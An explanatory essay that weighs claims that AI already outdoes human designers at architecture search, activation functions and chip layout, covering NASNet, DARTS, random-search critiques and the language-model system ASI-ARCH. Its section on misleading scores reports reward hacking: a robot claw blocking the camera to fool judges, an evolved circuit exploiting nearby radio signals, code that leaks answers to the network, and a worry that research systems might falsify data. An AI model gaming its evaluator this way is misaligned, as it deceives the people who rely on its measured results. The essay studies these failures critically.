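# Do AI systems already outperform humans at parts of AI research? Architecture search, chip design and activation functions

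## What the claim says and what would show it

Building an AI system involves many smaller design jobs, such as choosing the architecture of the neural network (its layers and the connections between them), the activation function (a simple nonlinear function applied to values as they pass through the network), the training procedure, and the layout of the chip that runs the network. For a long time, engineers did most of this by hand. Since about 2016, researchers have published programs that do some of these jobs, and many of the papers report results that match or beat the best human designs. The automated design of learning systems is called automated machine learning, or AutoML.

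Bingham's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Optimizing Neural Networks through Activation Function Discovery and Automatic Weight Initialization*, states the claim bluntly: "AI can design better AI than humans can." He bases this on a historical pattern. Programmers once specified the edges and corners that image classifiers used, until networks learned better features from data, and he sees the design of algorithms going the same way.

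Writers on AI risk read the same results as early signs of AI improving AI. In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Ngo (2022) lists AI-generated improvements among his reasons to expect superhuman systems soon after human-level ones. In a later version of the paper, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) say that developers increasingly use machine learning to develop architectures, algorithms, training data and chips. Woodside goes further in *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* (2022), saying that "recursive self-improvement is already here". The term usually means a process in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. His examples include architecture search, Google's use of machine learning on its AI chips, and neural networks that ran on NVIDIA processors and helped design more efficient ones.

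Woodside turned the post into a public list, *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023), which by October 2023 had 39 entries and a warning that it was not exhaustive. The list is good evidence that researchers use AI to build AI, but much weaker evidence that the AI does the work better than they would. Most of the ten newest entries concern language models that write prompts, produce training data or criticise their own answers. Only one of the ten, in which GPT-4 searches for architectures, is about designing a network.

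The people who make the claim also hedge it. Bingham says that AI systems do not yet improve themselves recursively and that AutoML allows only "a single step of self-improvement". Woodside grants that all his examples depend on humans to work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that "the feedback loop has already begun", then adds that humans still validate the chip designs and decide which machine-found algorithms to deploy. François Chollet, a Google engineer who doubts that an intelligence explosion will come, argued in 2017 that if recursive self-improvement were going to happen, "it would already be happening". *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) quotes this remark with approval. Woodside would presumably reply that recursive self-improvement is already happening, but slowly and with human involvement.

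Part of that disagreement is about words and can be set aside for now. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a change to one component need not improve a system's general ability to do research. Whether machines beat humans at designing the components is a separate, narrower question that is much easier to check.

### The loop

Nearly all the cases use the same kind of search. Surveys of neural architecture search (NAS), the automated search for a network's layers and connections, follow *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken and colleagues, 2018) in dividing this process into three parts. The search space contains every design the program can propose, the search strategy picks designs from it, and the performance estimation strategy, or evaluator, scores each design. In symbols, the program looks for the design $A$ in the search space $\mathcal{A}$ that maximizes $R(A)$,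 where $R$ is the evaluator. For a network, $R(A)$ might be the percentage of images that design $A$ classifies correctly after training. For a chip, it might come from a circuit simulator.

To start a run, humans specify the search space and the evaluator. The program proposes a design, the evaluator scores it, and the program uses the score to decide what to propose next. This repeats hundreds or thousands of times until the computing budget runs out, and the result is the best design found. The program can rarely try every design. For example, one of Bingham's search spaces for activation functions contains more than ten trillion candidates.

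People do a lot of the designing before the loop starts. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) describes AutoML methods as optimising "inside human-specified spaces". If the space contains only sensible combinations of parts that experts already know to work well, even a careless search will find a decent design. But this also limits novelty, because the program can never propose a design that people left out of the space. *Automated Architecture Design for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes this trade-off. It also distinguishes adaptive searches, which use earlier scores to choose the next candidates, from non-adaptive ones, which don't. Random sampling is the simplest non-adaptive search, and it is a useful baseline because it needs almost no ingenuity.

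### How programs choose the next design

Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a system by trial and reward. Here the system is a "policy", often a neural network itself, that assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(A)$ to each design $A$; the symbol $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers. The program draws a design, obtains its score $R(A)$, and in the simplest version moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction

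$$(R(A)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A),$$

where $b$ is the average of recent scores. A design that scores above the average becomes more likely next time and one that scores below it becomes less likely. Zoph and Le's architecture search of 2016 and AlphaChip, Google's system for laying out chips, both learn from reward in this general way.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of designs instead of a policy. The program scores every design, favours the best, and alters them to make new ones. Bingham's first system represents an activation function as a tree of mathematical operations. A mutation swaps one operation in the tree for another at random. A crossover exchanges branches between two good functions. With fifty functions in each generation, the network's accuracy with the best function rose from 92.2% in the first generation to 93.9% in the tenth.

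The newer form uses a loop close to the evolutionary one, except that the design is a piece of source code and a language model alters it. The system prompts the model to improve on one or more programs that scored well, runs the result, and stores it with its score. Random mutations usually break a program, whereas a language model trained on a lot of code can attempt changes that make sense. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites two such systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, as evidence that this kind of search can discover new mathematical constructions and algorithms. The search space is much larger, in principle anything that can be written as code, but humans still have to supply the evaluator.

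### Four meanings of "outperforms humans"

A report that a machine outperformed human experts may mean any of these:

1. The design beats the best published human design on some score (the score test).
2. The system beats a human expert who has the same time and the same computing power (the equal-budget test).
3. The clever search beats a simple automated search, such as random sampling from the same space, so that the credit is its own (the simple-search test).
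4. Practitioners adopt the design (the adoption test).

An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose the best published human-designed network for some task classifies 95.0% of test images correctly. A team builds an RL search that trains 10,000 candidate networks for two hours each on a graphics processor (GPU), using 20,000 GPU-hours in all. The best candidate scores 95.4%, and averages the same when the team retrains it several times. It has passed the score test, and the team can truthfully write that its system found a better network than any human had published.

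Now suppose the people who designed the human network get 20,000 GPU-hours and the same three months. Their original project used perhaps 300 GPU-hours and stopped at the published figure of 95.0%. With the larger budget, they widen the layers, train for longer, tune the settings they had guessed the first time, and reach 95.6%, so the search fails the equal-budget test.

The simple-search test comes next, and it replaces the RL policy with a random-number generator. The generator draws 10,000 designs from the same search space, the same code trains them, and the best one scores 95.4%, so the search fails this test as well. The network that beat the published one came from a search space written by humans and a lot of computing, and the learning named in the paper's title added nothing.

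Real searches have differed in computing time by more than the invented ones. *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports the time taken by two searches on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images: 27 GPU-days for an evolutionary method and 22,400 GPU-days for another, which is about 61 years on a single processor. A comparison of final accuracies that omits these figures gives little evidence about who is the better designer.

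Bingham compared his method with simple searches, with mixed results. In a large space of activation functions, evolution found good candidates faster than random sampling, but it found functions that consistently beat the standard ones only when it used the network's loss (a finer-grained measure of error) as the score. He also tried every function in a much smaller space. The best function from that exhaustive search and the best from evolution both gave a median accuracy of 94.1% on CIFAR-10, so using evolution to search the larger space did not improve accuracy on that benchmark. ReLU, the usual human choice, gave 94.0%, and Swish, which an earlier automated search had produced, gave 93.8%.

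The adoption test depends on things that the score leaves out. Engineers may reject a slightly more accurate network because it runs slowly on their hardware or is hard to program, or they may keep an old design out of habit. Failure to catch on is therefore weak evidence that a design is bad, while wide use over several years by people who had no part in the discovery is fairly strong evidence that it is good.

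### How a score can mislead

All four tests lean on measurements somewhere, and a search puts measurements under unusual strain.

The most common problem is that training every candidate in full takes too long, so most searches rely on a proxy score, a quicker measurement that stands in for final quality. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey that draws on a thousand papers, gives the example of learning-curve extrapolation, in which the program trains a network briefly and predicts its final accuracy. Some proxies require no training. Bingham's search trained each network for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), then retrained the best functions for 200. The ranking can change between those two points. If one design reaches 90% accuracy after 50 epochs and 94% after 200, while another reaches 88% and then 95%, a search that uses only the epoch 50 scores will discard the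 better design.

Luck can also raise the winning score. Training starts from random weights, so the same design trained twice gives slightly different accuracies. A design's measured score is its true quality plus an error, and a program that picks the highest score out of thousands selects partly for quality and partly for a lucky error. Suppose all 10,000 candidates in the earlier invented example had a true accuracy of exactly 95.0%, with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1 points. If the errors followed a bell curve, the best of 10 would show about 95.15% on average, the best of 100 about 95.25%, and the best of 10,000 about 95.4%. Luck alone would then produce the whole advertised lead, even though no candidate was better than the human design.

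In practice the candidates do differ. If true quality varies with standard deviation $\sigma_q$ and the error with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, and both follow bell curves, then the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that will survive a retest is, on average,

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

When the spreads are equal, half the lead disappears. Retraining the winner several times from new random weights and testing it on data not used in the search corrects for this, and takes little compute. The team in the example did the retraining, which is why its 95.4% counted. Bingham's 94.1% is likewise the median of five new runs, but its lead over ReLU is only ten images in a test set of 10,000, which is weak evidence. He reports statistically significant gains on CIFAR-100, a harder set. Retraining can't correct for the selection researchers make when they try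 several search methods and publish only the one that worked, and readers don't see the methods that failed.

Reward hacking, the worse problem, means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of producing a better design. Ngo recalls a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball. Human judges watched through a camera and rewarded what looked like success, and the robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the ball. In the later version of the paper, Ngo and his co-authors give an example closer to chip design. An evolutionary search meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, produced a circuit that used radio signals from nearby computers. They connect such failures with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

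Retraining a design and measuring it again exposes a lucky score, but it doesn't catch a design that exploits a flaw in the evaluator, because the flaw is still there. Catching that takes a different evaluator, or a person who looks at how the design gets its score. The danger probably grows as the search is given more freedom. A program that can only choose the width of a layer has few ways to exploit the evaluator, whereas one that writes its own code might store the expected answers or interfere with the timer that measures its speed. Ngo raises a similar worry about research itself, writing that a system trained to produce novel scientific findings might learn to value compelling results and falsify its data.

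## Neural architecture search from 2016 to 2020

Neural architecture search is the earliest well-known case and the one that outsiders have checked most thoroughly. Its modern form began with an experiment at Google that used a very large amount of computing power. By the end of 2019, other groups had rerun enough of the field's experiments to attribute a large share of the gains to the work of human researchers.

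### The controller

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) is based on the observation that a list of settings can describe a network. For an image classifier made of convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image to detect local patterns, the list gives the height, width and number of filters in each layer in turn. A recurrent neural network can generate such a list because it produces a sequence one item (a token) at a time, using each item as input for the next step. Zoph and Le's network, which they called the controller, was small, with two layers of 35 units each.

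One round of the search on CIFAR-10 went like this:

1. The controller gives a probability to each allowed filter height (1, 3, 5 or 7), and the program draws one. It does the same for the width and for the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64), then moves on to the next layer.
2. For each new layer, the controller also gives a probability to a direct connection from every earlier layer, and the program draws those too.
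3. The program builds the network and trains it for 50 epochs on 45,000 images.
4. It measures accuracy on 5,000 validation images kept out of training, takes the best figure from the last five epochs and cubes it. The result is the reward.
5. The program adjusts the controller's weights so that choices that led to high rewards become more likely.

Cubing stretches the differences near the top. Accuracies of 90% and 95% become rewards of about 0.73 and 0.86.

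The last step needs a special rule. Ordinary training works out how the error changes when each weight changes a little, but a filter height jumps from 3 to 5 with nothing in between, so accuracy has no slope to follow. Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a rule from 1992 that has the same form as the simple RL update in the previous section. They added it up over all the choices in a network and averaged it over a batch of networks:

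$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(R_k-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log \pi_\theta(a_{k,t}\mid a_{k,1},\dots,a_{k,t-1})$$

Here $m$ is the number of networks in the batch, $T$ is the number of choices that make up one network, and $a_{k,t}$ is choice number $t$ in network $k$. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the controller, with weights $\theta$, assigned to that choice given the earlier ones. Moving the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ makes the choice more likely. $R_k$ is the reward of network $k$, and $b$ is a moving average of past accuracies. RL researchers call $b$ the baseline, which here does not mean a rival design.

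Suppose $b$ is 0.75 and a network scores 0.80. Every choice in that network becomes slightly more likely, including any bad ones. Over thousands of networks, the bad choices also appear in poor designs, which cancels their gains. The method would still work on average without $b$, but because all rewards are positive, every design the program tried would become more likely, and good designs would differ from bad ones only in the size of the increase. Subtracting $b$ makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

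The program ran 100 copies of the controller, each training eight networks at a time, so it used 800 graphics processors at once. The networks began with six layers and grew by two layers after every 1,600 samples. The search trained 12,800 networks. A later paper from the same group reports that the search took 28 days, which comes to 22,400 GPU-days.

### What the first search found

The main result was a test error of 3.65% on CIFAR-10. The best previous network of a similar kind, a hand-designed DenseNet, had an error of 3.74%. The difference of 0.09 percentage points is nine images in a test set of 10,000.

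Human choices also contributed to the 3.65% error. The controller's best network had an error of 4.47%, in a version of the search with pooling layers (which shrink the image) at layers 13 and 24. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which raised the number of parameters from 7.1 million to 37.4 million and cut the error to 3.65%. They also list a newer DenseNet with an error of 3.46%, but don't treat it as a direct comparison because it uses a parameter-saving technique that they had not used. In their abstract, they claim only that the method "rivals" the best human-invented architecture, which is about right.

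The second experiment used Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text that researchers use to test language models. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that updates a network's memory after each word. The usual human choice was the LSTM, which dates from 1997. The search space held about $6 \times 10^{16}$ cells, and the program could try 15,000 of them.

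The best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the previous best model, but its network had 54 million parameters and the previous best had 24 million. At 25 million parameters the new cell scored 64.0, so its lead at roughly equal size was 2.0 points rather than 3.6. The cell also improved Google's translation system slightly when it replaced the LSTM there without any retuning, and the controller found better cells than random search did.

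### NASNet and the cell

Running the same search directly on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, would have taken far too much computation. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) instead searched for a building block on CIFAR-10 and reused it on ImageNet. They had noticed that the best human designs repeat one pattern many times, so they fixed the network's overall layout by hand, as a stack of identical cells, and had the controller design only the inside of the cell.

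The plan uses two kinds of cell. A normal cell keeps the image at the same size, and a reduction cell halves its height and width. Each cell consists of five blocks, and for each block the controller makes five choices: two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way of combining the results. It picks the operations from 13 that were common in the literature. The controller makes 50 choices for the pair of cells, however deep the finished network is. To move to larger images, the researchers stacked more copies of the cells and trained all the weights from scratch.

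The search trained 20,000 small networks for 20 epochs each, using about 500 GPUs for four days, or roughly 2,000 GPU-days. The researchers then fully trained the top 250 to pick the best one. On ImageNet, the top label from their largest network, NASNet-A, was correct for 82.7% of images, 1.2 points above the best published hand-designed network. SENet, an unpublished human design, also reached 82.7%, but it needed 42.3 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, compared with 23.8 billion for NASNet-A. Among networks small enough for a phone, NASNet-A scored 74.0% and the best human design 70.9%. These margins are much harder to attribute to luck than a margin of nine images, and the search that produced the cell did not use ImageNet.

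The CIFAR-10 comparison is less clear because the ranking depended on cutout, a training technique unrelated to architecture search that blanks out a random square of each training image. With cutout, NASNet-A had 2.40% error and the best human design, a Shake-Shake network of about the same size, had 2.56%. Without it, NASNet-A had 2.97% error and the human design had 2.86%.

Zoph and colleagues also compared their controller with random search, using the same search space and the same compute. The best network found by reinforcement learning was over 1% more accurate on CIFAR-10 than random search's best, and its top 5 and top 25 networks were also more accurate on average. These accuracies were measured after 20 epochs of training, as a proxy for accuracy after full training. The researchers noted that the gap was smaller than in the 2016 work and took this as a sign that the new search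 space was well built.

### Evolution, gradients and scaling

Architecture search turned out not to need RL. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) kept the NASNet search space but replaced the RL controller with evolution. The program maintains a population of 100 trained networks. At each step it draws 25 of them, copies the most accurate, makes one random change to the copy (usually rerouting a connection or replacing an operation), trains it and deletes the oldest network in the population.

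Evolutionary programs often delete the worst network, but this one deletes the oldest, which protects against lucky scores. A network that trained unusually well by chance is soon deleted, and its design lasts only if its copies also do well when the program trains them from scratch.

The search ran on 450 GPUs for seven days, or about 3,150 GPU-days. The best architecture it found, AmoebaNet-A, had 3.34% error on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.41% for a NASNet-A of similar size. On ImageNet, a version the size of NASNet reached 82.8% accuracy. The researchers then enlarged it from 87 million to 469 million parameters and reached 83.9%, a record at the time.

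Costs like these kept most university groups out. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, brought the price down to a few GPU-days by dropping the practice of training candidates one at a time. In DARTS, a single large network contains every candidate. Wherever the design calls for a choice of operation, the network computes all of them and takes a weighted mixture:

$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'\in\mathcal{O}}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\;o(x)$$

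$\mathcal{O}$ is the set of candidate operations, $x$ is the input, and $\alpha_o$ is an adjustable number that controls how much operation $o$ contributes. The fraction turns these numbers into shares that add up to one. Because the shares vary smoothly, accuracy now has a slope, and ordinary gradient descent can do the search. The program alternates between improving the network's weights on the training data and the $\alpha$ values on the validation data. At the end it keeps only the operations with the largest shares and trains the resulting network from scratch.

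DARTS reached 2.76% error on CIFAR-10 and a perplexity of 55.7 on Penn Treebank. Its phone-sized network classified 73.3% of ImageNet images correctly, slightly fewer than NASNet-A.

Tan and Le's EfficientNet (2019) combined automated search with a scaling rule designed by humans. A search that rewarded accuracy and penalised computation produced a small network. The researchers then increased its depth, width and input image resolution together, in fixed proportions. The largest version scored 84.3% on ImageNet with 66 million parameters, matching an earlier AmoebaNet that had more than 500 million.

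### Random search with a proper budget

All these papers except the last, which was about scaling, discussed random search, but several tested very few random architectures. The paper on ENAS, a successor to the 2016 method that needed less computation, tested one. Liu and colleagues tested 8 on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) gave random search roughly as much computing time as DARTS used.

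Their simplest version is random search with early stopping. The program trains randomly chosen architectures for one epoch each, then repeatedly keeps the best quarter and trains those four times as long, up to 300 epochs. It evaluated more than 300 architectures on Penn Treebank in two GPU-days and more than 700 on CIFAR-10 in nine.

A second version of random search uses one large set of weights for all architectures, as ENAS and DARTS do to reduce computation. For each small batch of training data, the program draws a random architecture and updates only the weights that architecture uses. It then scores thousands of random architectures with the shared weights, without training them separately, and retrains the best from scratch.

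The table gives CIFAR-10 results, most of which Li and Talwalkar collected. The networks in all but the first two rows were trained with cutout or a similar set of tricks.

| Network | Who or what chose the design | Parameters (millions) | Search cost (GPU-days) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-BC | people | 25.6 | – | 3.46 |
| 2016 controller's network, enlarged | RL and people | 37.4 | 22,400 | 3.65 |
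| Shake-Shake | people | 26.2 | – | 2.56 |
| NASNet-A (small) | RL | 3.3 | 2,000 | 2.65 |
| AmoebaNet-B | evolution | 2.8 | 3,150 | 2.55 |
| DARTS | gradient descent | 3.3 | 5 | 2.76 |
| Random, early stopping | random search | 2.2 | 9 | 3.03 |
| Random, shared weights | random search | 4.3 | 9.7 | 2.85 |

DARTS still beats both random searches, but most of its apparent advantage came from comparison with a weak baseline, the 3.29% that Liu and colleagues had published for random search. On Penn Treebank, random search with shared weights scored 55.5, slightly better than DARTS. A repeat with new random seeds scored 56.5, so the lead was much smaller than the variation between runs.

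The same comparison on Penn Treebank weakens the claim that machines had overtaken human designers of recurrent cells. By 2019 a plain LSTM with better regularisation (methods that stop a network from memorising its training data) scored 57.3. Automatic tuning of its settings, with no change to the cell, lowered this to 56.3. An LSTM with a human-designed change to its output layer scored 54.4, better than any cell on the list found by search. The controller's cell had beaten LSTMs in 2016, before anyone had learned to train them well. The newer training methods might have improved that cell too, so the later scores don't prove it was worse, but they do suggest that training methods mattered more than the choice of cell.

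Li and Talwalkar then examined 12 papers that had introduced search methods at the leading machine-learning conferences since 2018. Six provided code for both the search and the final evaluation, but none provided the random seeds needed to reproduce the results exactly. Rerunning DARTS with new seeds gave nearly the published result, 2.78% against 2.76%, but the intermediate rankings were unreliable. In four trials, the architecture that ranked first after 100 epochs of training ranked last after 600.

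### How much the architecture mattered

If random search does nearly as well as a clever search, the search space may simply contain few bad designs. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested this with eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method and dataset they drew eight architectures at random from the method's own space, ran the search eight times, and trained all sixteen networks with the method's own code. The measure was relative improvement,

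$$RI = 100\times\frac{Acc_m-Acc_r}{Acc_r},$$

where $Acc_m$ is the average accuracy of the searched networks and $Acc_r$ that of the random ones.

This test is lenient because it compares the searched networks with the average random network, whereas random search would keep the best of many. The searched networks still did worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 combinations. Only PDARTS, a DARTS variant, did better on all five datasets. The largest gain on CIFAR-10, which researchers had used to tune most of the methods, was 0.69 points.

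Training tricks made a far larger difference. Yang and colleagues took eight random architectures from the DARTS space and trained them under ten recipes, ranging from a plain one to one with every popular trick, including cutout, longer training and wider layers. The fullest recipe beat the plainest by over 3 percentage points. With the full recipe, the best of the eight random networks reached 98.15% accuracy, a quarter of a point below the best published result.

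They also fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS search space. Accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The published DARTS result, 97.24%, is less than one standard deviation above that mean.

Retraining an architecture with a different random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average. If accuracy follows a bell curve both across architectures and across seeds, then by the formula in the previous section, about three quarters of a winner's lead over the average would remain in a retest. So the architectures differ in quality, but by so little that changing the seed reorders the ranking considerably.

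Yang and colleagues also replaced the DARTS set of operations with a deliberately inefficient one, full of large filters, and accuracy changed by only 0.18 points. The number of cells in the stack, which people choose, had a much larger effect. Accuracy therefore seems to depend mostly on the network's overall structure, which people design and no search in this space can change.

Besides limiting novelty, a narrow search space is a poor fit for new domains because building a good one takes prior knowledge of the data, as Kyriakides and Margaritis (2020) point out in *An Introduction to Neural Architecture Search for Convolutional Networks*.

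### What the critiques leave standing

The best evidence for the search methods predates these critiques. Real and colleagues ran evolution, RL and random search five times each, with the same code and 20,000 networks per run. Evolution and RL were about equally accurate, and both beat random search in every comparison of the final networks as a group. Learning from earlier scores does help, at least at that scale. Li and Talwalkar call the comparison thorough but object that the random search didn't use early stopping, which can make random search many times faster. Real and colleagues acknowledge that random search might match the other two methods if it ran for a very long time.

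The critique by Yang and colleagues is also limited in scope. They tested eight search methods, all of which took less than four GPU-days, and six were variants of DARTS. They did not test NASNet or AmoebaNet, which had the strongest ImageNet results.

Search also saves computing time. The best of the 214 random networks would probably still have an error of about 2.6% on a retest, slightly better than DARTS. But Liu and colleagues put one full training run at 1.5 GPU-days, so finding that network by training all 214 takes around 320 GPU-days, while DARTS needs about five. That saving makes search useful even if random sampling would eventually find networks that are just as good.

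Zoph and colleagues called the new search space the main contribution of their paper. That description is fair, but because people designed the space, it weakens the claim that NASNet is an AI that designs better AI than people can.

Random search is still automation, though, and the critiques don't show that a human expert would have done as well in the same time. None of these groups gave a team of designers 2,000 GPU-days, so the equal-budget comparison remains open. The closest evidence is the tuned LSTM, which hints that the human designs still had plenty of room for improvement.

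### Which designs people used

EfficientNet is the clearest success. For several years it was a standard choice for image tasks, and MobileNetV3, another Google network that came partly from search, was common on phones. The searches behind both networks scored candidates on the computing resources they needed as well as their accuracy. Balancing accuracy against speed on a particular chip is tedious for a person and well suited to automated search.

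Other networks found by search were used less widely. AmoebaNet-D won a Stanford contest, DAWNBench, for the lowest cost of training on ImageNet, although the researchers had derived it by extrapolating the evolutionary run by hand. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, included the 2016 recurrent cell as NASCell, but the LSTM remained the usual choice. The most influential part of NASNet was arguably its search space, which AmoebaNet used and DARTS adapted. ResNet, a hand-designed network from 2015, was widely used throughout the period.

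People designed the most important architecture of the period, the Transformer. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it in 2017, and it soon displaced recurrent networks in language processing and became the basis of large language models. The 2016 search could not have found it, because that search's language experiments covered only recurrent cells, which process text one word at a time, and the Transformer has no recurrence. In 2019 another Google team ran an evolutionary search that started from the Transformer and found a somewhat more efficient variant, the Evolved Transformer. Most later large language models kept the human design, with changes people made by hand.

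## Architectures designed by language-model agents

Older searches chose from options that people had written, whereas a language model can write a layer's code directly. Since 2025, several groups have used language models to propose a design, program it, train it and decide what to try next.

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes an early large experiment of this kind. In its system, Genesys, one language model proposed a change to a known network, another looked for flaws in the proposal, and others wrote the code piece by piece. Genesys trained 1,062 new designs, starting at 14 million parameters and testing progressively fewer at larger sizes, up to 350 million. The best outperformed GPT-2 and Mamba2, a human design from 2024, on six of nine benchmarks.

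A month later, a group based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University made a much larger claim. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's system, ASI-ARCH, as the "first demonstration of Artificial Superintelligence for AI research". The title refers to a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to professional players but turned out to be strong. A later revision counts 105 winning designs instead of 106 and describes ASI-ARCH simply as an autonomous system for architecture research.

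Several of the same researchers described the run again in *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), as one of three tests of a more general system. The number of experiments and the table of results are the same, so the second paper is not a replication.

### Linear attention and DeltaNet

ASI-ARCH worked on one part of a language model, the attention layer. A Transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, attention compares a query vector with a key vector from every earlier token and averages the corresponding value vectors, giving more weight to better matches. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

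Linear attention avoids this by keeping a summary of the earlier tokens instead of all their keys and values. The summary is a matrix $S$ of fixed size. In the simplest version, the layer adds each new key $k_t$ and value $v_t$ to the matrix and reads it with the query $q_t$:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t.$$

The computation per token no longer depends on the length of the preceding text. But a fixed-size matrix can hold only so much information, and new entries interfere with old ones.

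DeltaNet, the human design that ASI-ARCH started from, reduces the blurring. Before writing, it checks what the matrix already returns for the new key, then writes only the difference:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top.$$

Suppose the matrix returns 3 for a key of length one, and the new value for that key is 5. Simple linear attention adds the two, so the next lookup returns 8. DeltaNet with $\beta_t = 1$ adds the missing 2 and returns 5. With $\beta_t = 0.5$, it moves halfway and returns 4. Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, also lets old contents fade at a rate the network learns.

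Architecture design is a sensible place to test language-model agents. People have published many variants, so the baselines are not naive, and a new layer can replace the old one in the same network, which makes the two easy to compare.

### The loop and its score

ASI-ARCH has three modules, which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 models run, and a shared memory. The memory starts with about 150 notes taken from 100 papers on efficient attention. One round goes like this:

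1. The program picks a parent at random from the ten best designs so far, and four more from places 11 to 50 as examples.
2. The Researcher reads summaries of these designs and their results. It writes new code for the layer and a short explanation of the idea. Other models reject ideas that are too close to earlier ones, and code that does too much computation or lets the network see the tokens it is supposed to predict.
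3. The Engineer trains the network. If the code crashes, the Engineer gets the error log and has to repair the code. It also stops runs that are far slower than the others.
4. The Analyst studies the results, retrieves related notes from the literature and stores a report for later rounds.

The score that decides which designs become parents is

$$\text{Fitness}=\tfrac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}})+\sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}})+\text{LLM}_{\text{judge}}\right].$$

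The first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet in training loss and in benchmark accuracy. The function $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that magnifies small differences and flattens large ones. The last term is a score from 1 to 10 that another language model gives the design for qualities such as novelty and complexity. Liu, Nan and colleagues instructed that model to treat DeltaNet as a 5 and Gated DeltaNet as a 10, and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

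The judge's score strongly affects a design's fitness. If the sigmoid is the standard one, a design that only matches DeltaNet gets 0.5 on the benchmark term, so even an enormous gain in accuracy can add at most 0.17 to its fitness, whereas raising the judge's score from 5 to 10 adds 0.19. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that in later rounds the sigmoid compressed the measured differences between good designs, and the search shifted towards what they call subjective refinement.

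Liu, Nan and colleagues included the judge to prevent reward hacking, arguing that a search guided only by numerical scores will learn to maximise those scores. But the judge's mark is also a numerical score, and an elaborate design may score well with a language model without working any better. Their rule for suspiciously good results seems more useful. The program discards any network whose training loss falls more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because the code most likely gives the network access to the answers it is supposed to predict.

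### From 1,773 experiments to five models

ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments on networks of about 20 million parameters, each trained on a billion tokens. Of the resulting designs, 1,350 passed the first filter. The system retested the most promising of these at 340 million parameters, and Liu, Nan and colleagues called 105 of them state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The search used 20,000 GPU-hours, or about 830 GPU-days, while the 2016 controller used 22,400 GPU-days on much older processors.

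"State of the art" here means better than DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet at 340 million parameters. DeltaNet averaged 41.16 across seven benchmarks and Gated DeltaNet 42.10, while the 105 designs averaged between 42.37 and 44.58. All 105 also had lower training loss than both. This suggests that success at 20 million parameters carried over to a network 17 times larger. However, the training was very short, at a billion tokens, or about three per parameter, when a common rule of thumb recommends about twenty. The test therefore favours designs that learn quickly at the start.

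The headline claim rests on the five larger models. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Designer | Eight benchmarks used in the search | Six held-out benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | people | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | people | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | people | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| PathGateFusionNet | ASI-ARCH | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 |
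| ContentSharpRouter | ASI-ARCH | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | ASI-ARCH | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| HierGateNet | ASI-ARCH | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | ASI-ARCH | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

FusionGatedFIRNet beats DeltaNet by 0.97 points and Mamba2 beats DeltaNet by 0.34, so Xu and colleagues write that the best machine design gained nearly three times as much as the best human one. But this compares the best of five machine designs with a single human design. The five machine designs average 51.60, which is 0.56 points above DeltaNet and 0.22 above Mamba2. One of the five, AdaMultiPathGateNet, scores below Mamba2.

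The winner, FusionGatedFIRNet, also gets most of its lead over DeltaNet from the eight benchmarks that guided the search. It leads by 1.52 points on those and by 0.25 on the six that the search never used. The search may have partly overfitted to the benchmarks it used, or the held-out ones may be less sensitive, since Mamba2's lead disappears on them too.

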